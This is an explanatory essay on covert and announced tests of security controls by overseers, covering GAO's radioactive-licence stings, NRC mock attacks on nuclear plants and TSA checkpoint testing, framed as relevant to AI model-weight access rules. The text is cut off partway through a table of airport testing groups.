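# Covert testing of security controls by overseers, from nuclear plants and airports to AI model access

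## What a covert test is, and what it can show that a paper check cannot

A covert test of security is an authorized attempt to defeat a control, made without the knowledge of the people who operate it. A control is anything meant to stop or catch an intruder, such as a guard, a door, a background check, or a rule about who may hold a badge. *Investigative Operations* (Kutz, 2007) describes several such tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. Its investigators carried explosive components through airport checkpoints. They also talked their way into two Defense Department warehouses and drove off with about $1.1 million of sensitive military equipment, which the staff helped them load.

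Overseers run or order these tests. An overseer is a body with authority over the organization or unit under test, such as a regulator, an inspector general (a government department's independent auditor), a legislature's audit office or a company's board. Overseers mostly read policies, interview staff and go through files. The choice between that kind of review and a covert test now matters for companies that develop AI, which have their own rules on who may use a model and who may copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it. An overseer could read those rules or send someone to try to get around them.

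### One access rule, four checks

A control has design effectiveness if it would work when followed as written, and operating effectiveness if it works as people actually run it.

Roth (2016), then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that American airport workers need a background check before they receive a badge for unescorted access to secure areas. The check consists of a threat assessment by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a fingerprint search of criminal records, and proof that the applicant may work in the United States. An overseer might want to know whether this rule keeps unvetted people away from the aircraft.

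The easiest check is to read the rule and the airport's procedures for applying it. A careful reader can find gaps in the design, such as the lack of any requirement to take back a worker's badge if the worker fails a later check. But reading the documents can't show whether people follow them.

Interviews with the badge office show more of what happens in practice. Staff can explain what the document leaves out, such as who issues badges when the computer is down. But they answer from memory, know only their own part of the process, and have some reason to describe the procedure and omit the shortcut. A clerk may sincerely but wrongly believe that the office never issues a badge before the clearance arrives.

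Sampling the logs removes the dependence on memory. The overseer pulls a few hundred files and compares the date of each badge with the date of each clearance. This provides evidence of operating effectiveness and can cover years of work at many airports. It misses anything that was never recorded or was recorded falsely. If an employee holds a door open for a stranger, there is probably no record of it. An applicant with a convincing false identity leaves a file that looks clean.

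Finally, the overseer can send someone to apply for a badge under an invented name, or to walk up to the door without one. This tests the rule, the staff and the equipment together, including the parts that nobody thought to write down. But a few attempts over a few days give a poor estimate of how often the control fails, and if the tester gets in, someone still has to work out which part failed. A tester at the door also wouldn't discover that a real employee elsewhere in the airport has for months been carrying a badge that should have been revoked.

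### Who knows, who attacks, who judges

People often use "surprise test" for both unannounced and covert tests, which differ. In an announced test, the organization knows the date. In an unannounced test it does not, though its staff may recognize the test as soon as it starts, for example when an inspector arrives. In a covert test, the staff who run the control do not know that a test is happening, so the overseer sees something closer to an ordinary working day.

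A red team is a group of people authorized to act as the attacker. GAO uses the term more narrowly. Kutz reserves "red team" for operations conducted without advance notice to the tested agency, and calls those with notice "blue team" operations. An insider is a person with legitimate access who uses it for an unauthorized purpose. A trusted agent is one of the few people in the tested organization who know of the test and can stop it.

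Any test can be compared with others by who knows about it, who plays the attacker and who judges the result. Guards who know the date can rest, rehearse and put their best people on shift. The attacker's skill matters because a control that stops an amateur may not stop a professional. An organization that judges its own test has an interest in the result.

| Test | Who knows about it | Who plays the attacker | Who judges the result |
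|---|---|---|---|
| Force-on-force exercise (a mock armed attack on a nuclear site) | The plant, which has the date in advance | A mock adversary force, against the site's own guards | The nuclear regulator |
| Undercover test at an airport | The testers and their superiors; screeners and guards should not | Government testers posing as passengers or intruders | The office that sent them, such as an inspector general |
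| Insider test | Usually a few trusted agents | A tester who has, or pretends to have, an employee's access | An overseer, or the organization's own security office |

The nuclear exercise is therefore announced, not covert. It can still be a hard test of whether guards can win a fight, but it is much weaker evidence of how they perform on an ordinary night.

### GAO's attempts to obtain radioactive material

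Three covert tests that GAO ran on the licensing of radioactive material are among the best documented. Industry uses small sealed radioactive sources in equipment such as moisture gauges and oil-well instruments, and a terrorist could use the same material in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives. A buyer needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from an "agreement state", to which the NRC has handed this part of its authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities into categories by danger. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that can cause permanent injury, category 2 at ten times that amount, and category 1 at a thousand times.

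The tests look much alike on the three questions. The regulators did not know they were being tested, GAO investigators played the customers, and GAO judged the outcome. The investigators use only public information and forge documents only with equipment that anyone can buy. Kutz argues that their successes therefore show what a criminal with moderate means and no inside knowledge could do.

*Nuclear Security*, Senate testimony by Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), describes the first test. GAO investigators incorporated two bogus companies and in February 2007 mailed nearly identical licence applications, one to the NRC and one to an agreement state. An NRC examiner telephoned nine days later to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the machines to the company's office before moving them to a new construction site. The company had no office or construction site, but the investigators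 faxed the promise and received the licence about four weeks after applying. In the agreement state, the examiner said she would visit the premises first, and GAO withdrew its application.

The investigators then altered the NRC licence so that it appeared to allow unlimited quantities, and faxed it to two suppliers. Both quoted prices and agreed to ship. GAO did not complete the purchases, but the two orders together would have reached category 3.

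The failure was mostly in the design of the NRC's guidance. It had twelve screening criteria, including a web search for the company, but an examiner who saw no cause for suspicion could mark each one "no" or "not applicable", and a site visit was optional. An examiner could follow the guidance faithfully and still license a company that existed only on paper. The state that found the problem had a long-standing policy of making site visits.

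The NRC fixed that part of the design. From 2008 it directed its own offices to visit every unknown applicant, extended the requirement to the agreement states the next year, and told examiners to stop presuming good faith. To someone reading the new guidance, the problem would have seemed fixed, so GAO tested the process again. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes the three attempts. GAO set up three companies, rented an empty unit for each, and applied to one NRC office and two agreement states for a source just under the category 2 threshold. It did nothing to make the units look like working businesses, so that a proper visit would expose them.

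Two of the three regulators refused to issue a licence. One asked for a state business licence that GAO could not produce, and could not confirm the career history that GAO had made up for its radiation safety officer. The other wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business", and noticed that the building had no garage door for moving the source to a truck. The third regulator's official accepted the company's assurances and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. GAO used it to get one vendor to commit to selling a source, then altered it and got a commitment from a second vendor. Together the two sources would have made a category 2 quantity.

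This time the licensing failure was largely one of operation. According to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, all three regulators used essentially the same guidance, and the state's own review found that its official had not followed all the procedures. White (2016), on the NRC's blog, adds that the officials who refused had completed every step. The second purchase, however, exploited a flaw in the design, because no rule specifically required vendors to check a category 3 licence with the regulator. GAO's result, a licence and two offers, was not enough to tell these causes apart without the written guidance and an inquiry into what the official had done.

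The 2016 test also allows a rare direct comparison with ordinary oversight. The NRC reviews each regulator's programme, normally every four years. The regulator that licensed the fake company had satisfactory marks in every area at its latest review, and its application form was longer and more detailed than those of the other two regulators. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff. Someone using those ratings to predict which regulator would fail the test would probably have chosen the wrong one. The three cases show that a regulator can have good marks and a thorough form and still check very little on a visit. They are too few to discredit the rating system, since even a good office may have one careless official.

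For the third test, GAO bypassed the regulator and forged the licences itself. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), two vendors accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped category 3 sources. Investigators inspected the packages on arrival and refused delivery, so the material stayed with the shipper or went back to the vendor. GAO's summary mentions only those two purchases, but NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* reports that GAO used five shell companies with websites and attempted three domestic orders. The third order fell through because someone identified the licence as a fraud. GAO also began a test of customs checks on imported material but abandoned it over safety and security concerns.

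Across the three tests, sellers in the United States received six altered or forged licences and accepted five. GAO did not choose the sellers at random, so this rate cannot be applied to the whole market. It is still a poor record for a control that consists largely of checking a paper document.

GAO already knew about the weakness it used in its 2022 undercover test. It had described the missing verification requirement in 2016, and as early as 2007 a supplier's representative had told its investigators that his company did not check licence terms with the NRC. The test proved that someone could exploit the gap from start to finish and have a real shipment arrive. Such proof does not guarantee a fix. According to GAO's tracking page for *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, the NRC's commissioners could not reach a decision in March 2024 on a rule to require verification, and had taken no further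 action by March 2026.

None of the three tests involved ordering a category 1 or 2 quantity in a single purchase, which would have required the seller to verify the licence with the regulator. Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials* attributes GAO's choice in 2022 to those stricter requirements. The NRC says in its published answers to questions about the test that GAO agrees the stricter controls are effective. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about the controls' design, because nobody in these operations tried to get past them.

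### An audit that needed no undercover tester

Paper checks can show how a control works in practice as well as how it is designed, without an undercover tester. On 4 November 2026, for example, the Homeland Security inspector general published an audit, based on records, of how TSA enforces the airport badge rule. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports enforcement failures at about 20 airports.

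Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026) describes an airport that issued a worker's badge in late November 2023, before TSA had finished its assessment. TSA sent a "Do Not Issue" notice in mid-December. In February it made a preliminary finding that the worker was ineligible because it could not verify the worker's right to work in the United States, and in March it rejected the worker's further documents. The airport revoked the badge in late May, after 177 days by the auditors' count. The audit established that the control had failed repeatedly while the airport was on notice, though not that the worker was dangerous.

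The auditors also reviewed 4,658 inspection records from fiscal years 2021 to 2024. TSA had not consistently done the follow-up inspections it was supposed to do after finding that a badge had been issued too early, and some violations lasted as long as 1,082 days. No airport operator received a fine.

A covert tester could not have found most of this. Roth's office ran a covert test of access to secure airport areas in January 2012 and found weaknesses that, in Roth's account, could have let uncleared people reach aircraft and checked bags without an escort. That test gave evidence of what a stranger could do, while the 2026 audit identified violations that had already happened and how long they lasted.

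It could do so because the badge rule produces dated records and two organizations keep separate records of the same worker. Auditors compared 457 applicant files from five airports with TSA's system and found that the two did not always match. In one case, the airport's file listed an employee for a restricted security area, while TSA's system listed the same person for a public area only. An auditor with access only to TSA's system would have had no reason to check that employee further.

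## Mock attacks on US nuclear plants

The NRC stages mock attacks on nuclear plants because records can't show whether guards would win a gunfight, and undercover testers couldn't safely start one. In these force-on-force exercises, trained attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach a reactor's safety equipment while the plant's own guards try to stop them. The NRC has run the exercises since 1991, and a 2005 law requires it to hold them at every nuclear power plant at least once every three years. The industry has argued for almost thirty years about who should run them. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the plants should run them themselves after 2028.

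### The official attacker

Each exercise starts from the design-basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. It specifies the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, and the size of a vehicle bomb. The details are secret, but GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) summarizes the public version, in which several well-trained and dedicated people carry their weapons in by hand, with help from a knowledgeable insider. A 2007 revision added attackers who work in more than one team and come in from several points, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). The design-basis threat does not include attack from the air. NRC rules also exempt plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a provision that dates from 1967, when officials had in mind a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

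Whoever writes this description decides much of the test's result in advance. GAO examined how the NRC wrote its 2003 version, the first after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC's threat analysts used intelligence about terrorist attacks around the world, and the number of attackers they chose fell within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They then showed a draft to the industry, which objected that certain weapons were too expensive to defend against, or belonged to the kind of enemy that only a government should have to fight. The analysts dropped some of those weapons. The commissioners later left out two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use, because they judged it unreasonable to expect a private guard force to face them, though they had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable.

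NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their recommendations because of further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. GAO concluded that the process created the appearance of industry influence, and it recommended that a different office collect the industry's views. Danielle Brian, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told Congress that GAO had documented inappropriate influence, which went further than GAO's finding. By the commissioners' own reasoning, a plant that wins a mock attack has beaten the attacker that the NRC thinks a private company should be able to beat, and real attackers may be stronger.

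### From planning week to the attack

In 2025 an inspection took two separate weeks at the site. The NRC describes the routine in a background paper for its commissioners. In the first, the planning week, inspectors tour the site, study its written defence strategy and run tabletop drills, playing out attacks on a model of the plant. They want to know how many defenders there are, where each one goes when the alarm sounds, and where the strategy might fail.

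They also look for a route to a target set. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers its 2025 inspections, defines a target set as the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. For example, if either of two pumps could keep a core cool, the attackers would have to destroy both. The inspectors write attack scenarios aimed at the weak points they have found, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command.

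A standing team of attackers, the mock adversary force, turns each scenario into a detailed plan. The NRC approves the plan and gives it to the licensee, the company licensed to run the plant. The licensee needs it to prepare the simulations and brief the controllers, the referees who follow the guards and attackers. The attackers then rehearse for two weeks, during which the licensee may object to anything it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design-basis threat. An NRC procedure lets the licensee take these objections to the agency's managers. The two-week period will become three weeks from 2027, a change the NRC made after feedback from outside the agency. Because the licensee receives the plan in advance, some plant staff know it before the exercise, which depends on them keeping it secret from the guards who will take part.

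In the second week the licensee fields two guard forces, one to keep protecting the plant and one to take part in the exercise. Both sides fire blanks from weapons fitted with lasers, and sensors on their bodies register the hits. The attackers win if they simulate destroying everything in the target set. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* adds that the special-operations advisers assess the attackers too, which helps the inspectors avoid mistaking a weak attack for a strong defence. In 2025 each inspection had two exercises. Afterwards the inspectors judge both the fight and the plant's own critique of it. The NRC (2013) explained on its blog that if inspectors find a deficiency, they stay until the plant has put temporary measures in place.

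The exercise's rules limit what it tests. Guards simulate the call to the local police, but nobody tests how the police would respond. The exercise also stops once the guards have beaten the attackers. GAO observed that when guards win early, the inspectors never find out whether the inner defences would have held. Officials of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, told GAO that the inspections would be more valuable if the attackers could go on to challenge each layer of defence.

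### Four outcomes, and the results since 2018

The NRC sorted the exercises of 2025 into four classes.

| Outcome | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set by carrying out the plant's approved strategy | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers simulated destroying part of the target set, and the guards stopped them before they could finish | 1 |
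| Indeterminate | Something distorted the exercise so badly that nobody can reliably say who won | 0 |
| Ineffective | The attackers simulated destroying or disabling the whole target set | 2 |

These 33 exercises took place at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel factory. Bad weather prevented two more, and that autumn's government shutdown prevented a third.

An exercise can be indeterminate because the controllers made serious mistakes or because the guards won by methods that are not in the plant's strategy or training. The NRC wants to know whether the plan works when these guards carry it out, and a win by improvisation is poor evidence of that. NRC guidance on rating exercise failures leaves out the marginal class and uses only the other three, so a near miss would presumably count as a success under that guidance.

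In the mid-2000s, GAO observed an inspection at a site with impressive barriers, cameras and bullet-resistant posts. Mock attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. The NRC could not tell whether the guards had "killed" them first, partly because of problems with the laser equipment and partly because the plant had used volunteers without a security background as controllers. Although the result was inconclusive, the NRC made the licensee install extra equipment immediately and scheduled a second inspection. The licensee told GAO it spent $37 million in the six months between the two inspections. It raised guard posts that had stood at ground level, tore down buildings that gave attackers cover, and put more guards and cameras inside. At the second inspection, it defended the site adequately.

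Clear failures have been rare in recent years:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The zero for 2020 deserves little weight because the NRC halted these inspections for a time during the pandemic. All eight failures led to findings in the agency's lowest class, "very low" security significance. A plant whose guards failed to stop mock attackers from simulating a meltdown had to correct the weakness but faced no heavier formal consequence from the exercise.

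### Why the figures from the 1990s were so much worse

Plants failed far more often in the first version of the programme, which ran from 1991 to 2001. Edwin Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that 27 of those tested, or 47 percent, had failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown. Lyman is a physicist who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) covers all 80 evaluations up to September 2001, and its figures add up to 29 failures, or 36 percent.

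The 2025 figure of two losses in 33 exercises can't be compared directly with the earlier figures, because it counts single exercises. GAO counted an evaluation as a failure if the plant lost at least one of its exercises, and the 1998 figure also counts plants. If the two losses in 2025 happened at different sites, then two of the 18 sites failed, or 11 percent. The NRC has also reduced the number of exercises per visit from three in the mid-2000s to two and, since January 2026, to one, which gives each plant fewer chances to lose.

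The test conditions changed even more than the counting. In the 1990s plants could strengthen their defences before a test, and most did. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations the plant used more guards than its security plan provided for, on average 80 percent more. GAO compared the 45 evaluations whose reports mentioned extra guards, extra training or new barriers with the 35 whose reports mentioned none. Plants failed 22 percent of the first group and 54 percent of the second. The comparison is rough because, if the official's count is right, at least seven of the 35 also had extra guards, and plants that prepared may have been better run anyway. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many plants passed with a defence they did not normally have.

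Plants could also drop the added security the day after an exercise, because the NRC could hold them only to their security plans, which did not include it. The Department of Energy, which runs similar exercises at its own nuclear sites, gave up to a year's notice and also allowed upgrades, but it then required sites to write the upgrades into their plans and sent inspectors back to check. In November 2000, the NRC instead banned extra guards and barriers for the exercises.

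The mock attackers of the 1990s were weak. Licensees used off-duty guards, guards from other companies and plant managers, who had no training in attack tactics and in some cases had an interest in losing. Both sides generally carried rubber guns, and a referee decided who had shot whom. In one evaluation the referees could not tell when a weapon had "fired". The NRC also never tested plants against the full design-basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that if the attackers had used all their permitted capabilities, too many plants would have lost and the programme might not have survived.

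The NRC objected strongly to GAO's findings, commenting on a draft that GAO had ignored the changes made since September 2001. GAO answered in the published report that its subject was the NRC's oversight, and that the NRC had suspended both the annual inspections and the exercises. A month later, in a letter to Representative Edward Markey, the NRC (2003) complained again that GAO had misrepresented the high level of security at the plants and failed to recognize how much it had improved. By the end of 2004, the NRC had introduced a trained mock attack force, laser equipment, a stronger design-basis threat and exercises every three years instead of roughly every eight.

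Plants now lose much less often even though most of these changes made the test harder, so the improvement is probably real. NEI put the industry's spending on security between 2001 and 2006 at over $1.2 billion, and Lyman, a persistent critic of the NRC, agrees that the plants have improved significantly since the 1990s. Some of the gain may come from practice at the exercise itself, since every plant has now done it several times.

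### How much warning plants get

In the 1990s the NRC gave plants up to twelve months' notice of a mock attack. By 2006 it gave 8 to 12 weeks, according to GAO. That was shorter than the notice for other inspections, and in 2015 NRC staff proposed aligning the two so that plants could budget better and arrange for controllers from other sites. By early 2021, according to slides in NRC's *2021 FOF Inspection Activities* (2021), every plant had confirmed dates for its planning week and its exercise week. The schedule is not public.

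Keeping the date of a mock attack secret would be hard. The plant has to staff two guard forces without driving up overtime, and armed guards must not mistake the mock attackers for real ones. Even if the NRC sent no letter, the guards would have more than two weeks' warning when the inspectors arrived for the planning week.

Guards can learn more than the date of an attack. In the three inspections that GAO observed for its 2006 report, the night and day attacks followed the same timetable each time, and the attackers usually struck soon after the agreed start. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards where the attackers were heading. At another exercise, guards could watch the attackers take up position inside the fence. Each exercise also had many observers who had signed a form and seen the scenario. The NRC revised the safety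 checks and told its inspectors to watch for signs of leaks. Guards at a nuclear weapons plant saw the test plans themselves, as the section on secrecy describes.

An exercise held with notice can show that the defence strategy works when everyone is awake, in position and expecting trouble, but not how often they are. A plant could win both its exercises despite having any of the problems in three incidents that GAO's 2003 report includes from ordinary inspections: a guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour, an officer who falsified records of door checks while in another part of the plant, and guards who let several people through without a search after detectors had picked up metal on them.

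### The regulator's test or the industry's

According to Lyman, the failures of the 1990s embarrassed the industry, which pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC did so in summer 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the evaluation team, filed a formal dissent, which other NRC staff endorsed. When managers refused to reverse the decision, the dissenters went to the press, and the NRC had to bring the programme back.

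The NRC also began to reconsider how the exercises should work. NEI proposed that the plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik dissented again, calling this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was about to adopt the industry's plan when the September 11 attacks made any weakening of security politically impossible.

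The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then made the existing force-on-force exercises a legal requirement, as part of the security evaluations the Commission must conduct. It also requires the Commission to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results", but lets the Commission choose the measures, "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate".

The industry supplied the attackers, which created an obvious conflict of interest. When the NRC introduced a standing mock force in 2004, NEI hired the security company Wackenhut to provide it. Wackenhut also guarded many of the plants, so it could be on both sides of an exercise, with a business reason to want the defenders to look good. The NRC responded by separating the two roles. NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes a force that trains to the agency's own standards of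 fitness, tactics and marksmanship and has no part in the plant's defence. The industry still manages the attackers, with one team run by NEI and another by the plant operators Entergy and NextEra. In 2019 the commissioners agreed to let licensees set up more such teams, subject to the NRC's approval.

The 2025 exercises were therefore only partly independent of the industry. The NRC's background paper lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: a mock force separate from the plant, standard laser equipment that the NRC provides, and scenarios that the NRC writes with little involvement from the licensee. According to the paper, none of the three applies when the NRC merely observes a plant's own annual exercise.

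### What the commissioners decided in 2026

A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In July, NEI asked the agency to end NRC-led exercises. In September, it repeated the request and proposed a fallback in which the NRC would set a scenario's main features and keep the final say, while the licensee wrote the details.

The staff's answer, NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), bears the number SECY-26-0015 and went to the commissioners on 3 February. The staff took up NEI's fallback and did not propose that the NRC stop running the exercises. They made three proposals on the exercises:

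- The NRC would no longer label exercises "effective" or "ineffective", and a loss would no longer count as a violation in itself. Plants would still have to correct the weaknesses.
- A licensee could choose to write its own scenarios. The NRC would pick the target sets, the directions of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and would approve the result.
- The NRC would run two exercises in a single visit every three years. Since January it had been running one and observing another that the licensee conducted.

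The staff argued that a single exercise may end quickly, test only one narrow line of attack and leave most of the guards with little to do. If something spoils it, the inspectors have to come back.

The commissioners replied on 2 April 2026 in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They approved ending the labels and giving licensees a larger role in writing scenarios. They rejected the second exercise and told the staff to keep one, along with the observation of a licensee's exercise. They also went beyond the staff's recommendations by deciding that, after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts. The staff must send the commissioners a plan for the change by June 2028 and work with outside groups on any problems from "moving away from" the NRC's laser equipment and mock forces. If security performance declines significantly,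 the agency must adjust its oversight promptly.

Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, played down the loss of control, saying in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the NRC would still choose the target within the plant. The commissioners' memorandum does not settle who will choose it after 2028.

### The arguments over the change

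The NRC and the industry emphasize that the mock attacks take place under artificial conditions. Simulations and time-outs can skew a result, so a loss may reflect the rules of the exercise more than the quality of the guards. NRC staff cite "unattended openings", narrow passages through a security boundary, which are so hard to simulate that they have led to unfair fights and indeterminate results. The NRC plans to stop staging attacks through some of these openings and to assess them in other inspections. It also plans to evaluate an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many of the design-basis attacker's capabilities a single scenario may use. The staff concede that people may conclude the exercises do not test the full threat.

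This argument has some merit, since nobody could say whether the site that GAO observed in the mid-2000s had won or lost two of its exercises. But most of the recorded artificial conditions favoured the defenders, from the extra guards and untrained attackers of the 1990s to the predictable timing that GAO found later. A cap on complexity would give defenders another advantage. It would also turn something close to what the old programme's manager did quietly to keep the programme alive into official policy.

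The second argument concerns culture. Groom said that without the labels both sides would think about what they could learn and worry less about whether "the good guys won". Staff blamed the labels for a "win or lose" mindset and for disputes over scenarios. That is plausible, since a licensee that fears a public failure has good reason to contest a difficult scenario in the weeks before the exercise. However, the staff note that the NRC will have to change the format of its annual report to Congress, because there will be no formal outcomes to report. The series of yearly failures in the table above may therefore end with 2025, leaving Congress and other outsiders without a simple way to see whether plants are getting better or worse.

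The NRC staff put the existing force-on-force procedure at a nominal 393 inspector-hours per plant every three years. They estimated that the new one, with two exercises, would take 144 hours if the licensee wrote the scenarios and 208 if the NRC did. Running only one exercise would reduce either figure by about 32 hours. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the saving across all security inspections at about half the resources. These cuts are substantial, but the hours are small compared with what a plant spends on guards in a year, and the agency published no estimate of what the exercises cost the plants.

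Groom also defended the licensees' new role as a gain in realism: "They know their facilities better than we do." A plant's own security staff do know it better, and could probably design a more dangerous attack than any inspector, but they might not want to. The NRC staff took the idea partly from emergency drills, in which licensees already write the scenarios and look for their own mistakes. But an attacker, unlike a burst pipe, looks for the weakest point in the plan, so whoever plays the attacker has to want to find it, even when fixing it may cost the company millions.

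This is Lyman's main objection. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), a Union of Concerned Scientists statement released days after the vote, he called the future exercises "a stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling. He argues that they will break the 2005 law's rule on conflicts of interest, and he sees the decision as finally adopting the industry's self-assessment plan from before 2001. The NRC told Timothy Gardner of Reuters that the shift from pass-or-fail to training means "potential conflict of interest concerns are significantly reduced".

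A licensee gains less by rigging a test it cannot fail, as the NRC replies, but it would still save money by not discovering an expensive weakness, and a test that nobody can fail gives the regulator less to act on. Lyman's legal claim is less certain than his practical one. The law requires the Commission to conduct evaluations that include exercises, and a court might accept that watching an exercise and evaluating it is enough, particularly as Congress left the safeguards to the Commission's judgement. The strongest evidence for the practical claim comes from the NRC's own staff, who wrote in February that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot readily see in security plans, even at plants that have been through several rounds. By their account, an observed licensee exercise has none of the three safeguards that have protected the test until now.

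The plan due in June 2028 could restore some of them. The NRC could require a mock attack force from outside the company, keep choosing the target and attack route itself, or vary the start time so that the guards cannot predict it. It could do any of these without running the whole exercise. If the plan includes none of them, each plant will choose the attackers, plan the attack and know when it will start, and the NRC's role will be to observe.

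## Undercover attempts to get past airport screeners and into secured areas

In a good covert test, airport screeners are working an ordinary shift and should not know that a passenger works for the government, whereas guards in a nuclear exercise know that an attack is coming. American officials have run covert airport tests for decades. Many went wrong because screeners recognized the test or because nobody could work out afterwards why an item had got through.

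### A test at the checkpoint

The fullest public account of this testing is GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), for which investigators watched TSA run 26 tests at five airports. Each test follows a written scenario that specifies the forbidden item, where it is hidden and how it goes through security. The item may be a gun or a simulated bomb, and testers may hide it on their body, in a carry-on bag or in checked luggage. One of GAO's examples is an explosive device in a shoe.

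Two TSA offices write covert test scenarios and have chosen them in different ways. The Office of Inspection works from current intelligence about terrorists' methods and accepts only scenarios in which a real attack would kill people. Its specialists build each device and hide it the same way every time. Security Operations, which oversees the screeners, relied on its managers' judgement about which procedures screeners tend to get wrong. TSA's 2016 risk assessment contained 20 attack scenarios that went through the fast lanes for pre-vetted passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations tested in fiscal year 2017 used such a lane. Good scores on the other 29 would not have shown how well screening worked in those lanes. After GAO criticized this approach, TSA began to use its risk assessments when choosing Security Operations' scenarios.

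The tester queues like anyone else, with a story ready about the purpose of the trip. An officer compares the boarding pass with the tester's identity document. The tester walks through a metal detector or a body scanner while the bag goes through an X-ray machine. If a machine raises an alarm, screeners must resolve it with a pat-down, a bag search or a swab for traces of explosive.

TSA counts a covert test as a detection if the screeners recognize the item and keep it from getting past the checkpoint. An item that passes the X-ray unnoticed can therefore still count as detected if a later search finds it, while one that sets off the scanner can count as a miss if the officer doing the pat-down fails to find it.

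A single detection rate does not show those differences, so Inspection's statisticians and engineers design a separate data form for each scenario. Testers may record when they reached the checkpoint, whether the X-ray operator stopped the belt to look at the bag, and which company made the machine. After the test, the team meets with the screeners and their supervisors, tells them the result and reviews the correct procedure for anything they got wrong. The team can also ask them what happened. Federal law bars a screener who fails from doing that task again until completing remedial training.

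### Working out why an item got through

*Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019) sorted the failures found in the Homeland Security inspector general's tests into people, procedures and technology. Some screeners had grown complacent or did not think critically, some procedures were open to different interpretations, and some machines had technical limits. An overseer needs to know which of these caused a failure, because retraining screeners does not help when a machine cannot detect the item.

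In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then responsible for aviation security, tested the machines that scan checked bags for explosives. According to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, in most of the failures the machine raised the alarm but the operator cleared the bag without searching it. The FAA concluded that the operators' performance was a major factor, and the auditors suspected that they lacked practice. More than half the machines were screening fewer than 225 bags a day, although each was certified for 225 an hour.

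The cause of a failure can be harder to find when the machine misses the item. The Homeland Security inspector general tested checked-baggage screening again in 2014 and found failures by both people and equipment. Bumgardner told Congress that TSA had no process for finding out why its equipment had failed a test and could not independently check whether the machines met the correct detection standard. A miss could have come from a fault, a wrong setting or a limit of the design.

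In 2016 Security Operations gave its testers a web-based tool for recording the causes of failures. For each failure, the tester marks the task that went wrong, such as interpreting the X-ray image, and the step within it. The tester must also choose one of three root causes: the screener did not know what to do, did it badly, or did not think it important enough. Testers can often observe the task and the step, but the root cause is partly a judgement about what the screener was thinking, and choosing it can be subjective, according to the tool's training material.

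GAO watched testers choose a cause for each failure, and they picked the same one in most cases. They told GAO they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. A 2017 evaluation by Homeland Security's science office had already found that testers were unsure what the three causes meant. If TSA planned its training around the totals for each cause, it would partly be responding to its testers' habits.

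Comparing many tests is more dependable, because nobody has to guess what one screener was thinking. In *Covert testing at airports*, Wetter, Hardmeier and Hofer (2008) analyzed fourteen months of covert tests at a large European airport. They compared how well officers detected different objects in different hiding places. They also examined the length of the pat-down, the officer's sex, age and experience, and how the officer reacted on finding a weapon. They argued that covert tests come closer to real conditions than almost any other method. However, testers cannot hold the queue, the shift and the passenger traffic constant as an experimenter would, which makes the tests harder to compare.

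### Who runs the tests

Four groups test American checkpoints, and they differ mainly in how close they are to the people they test.

| Group | Who poses as the passenger | What the group tests | Tie to the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security inspector general | Inspectors from outside TSA | Screeners, procedures and equipment | None |
| TSA's Office of Inspection | Headquarters testers, who may not return to an airport within a set period | Screeners, procedures and equipment | None, though it belongs to the same agency |
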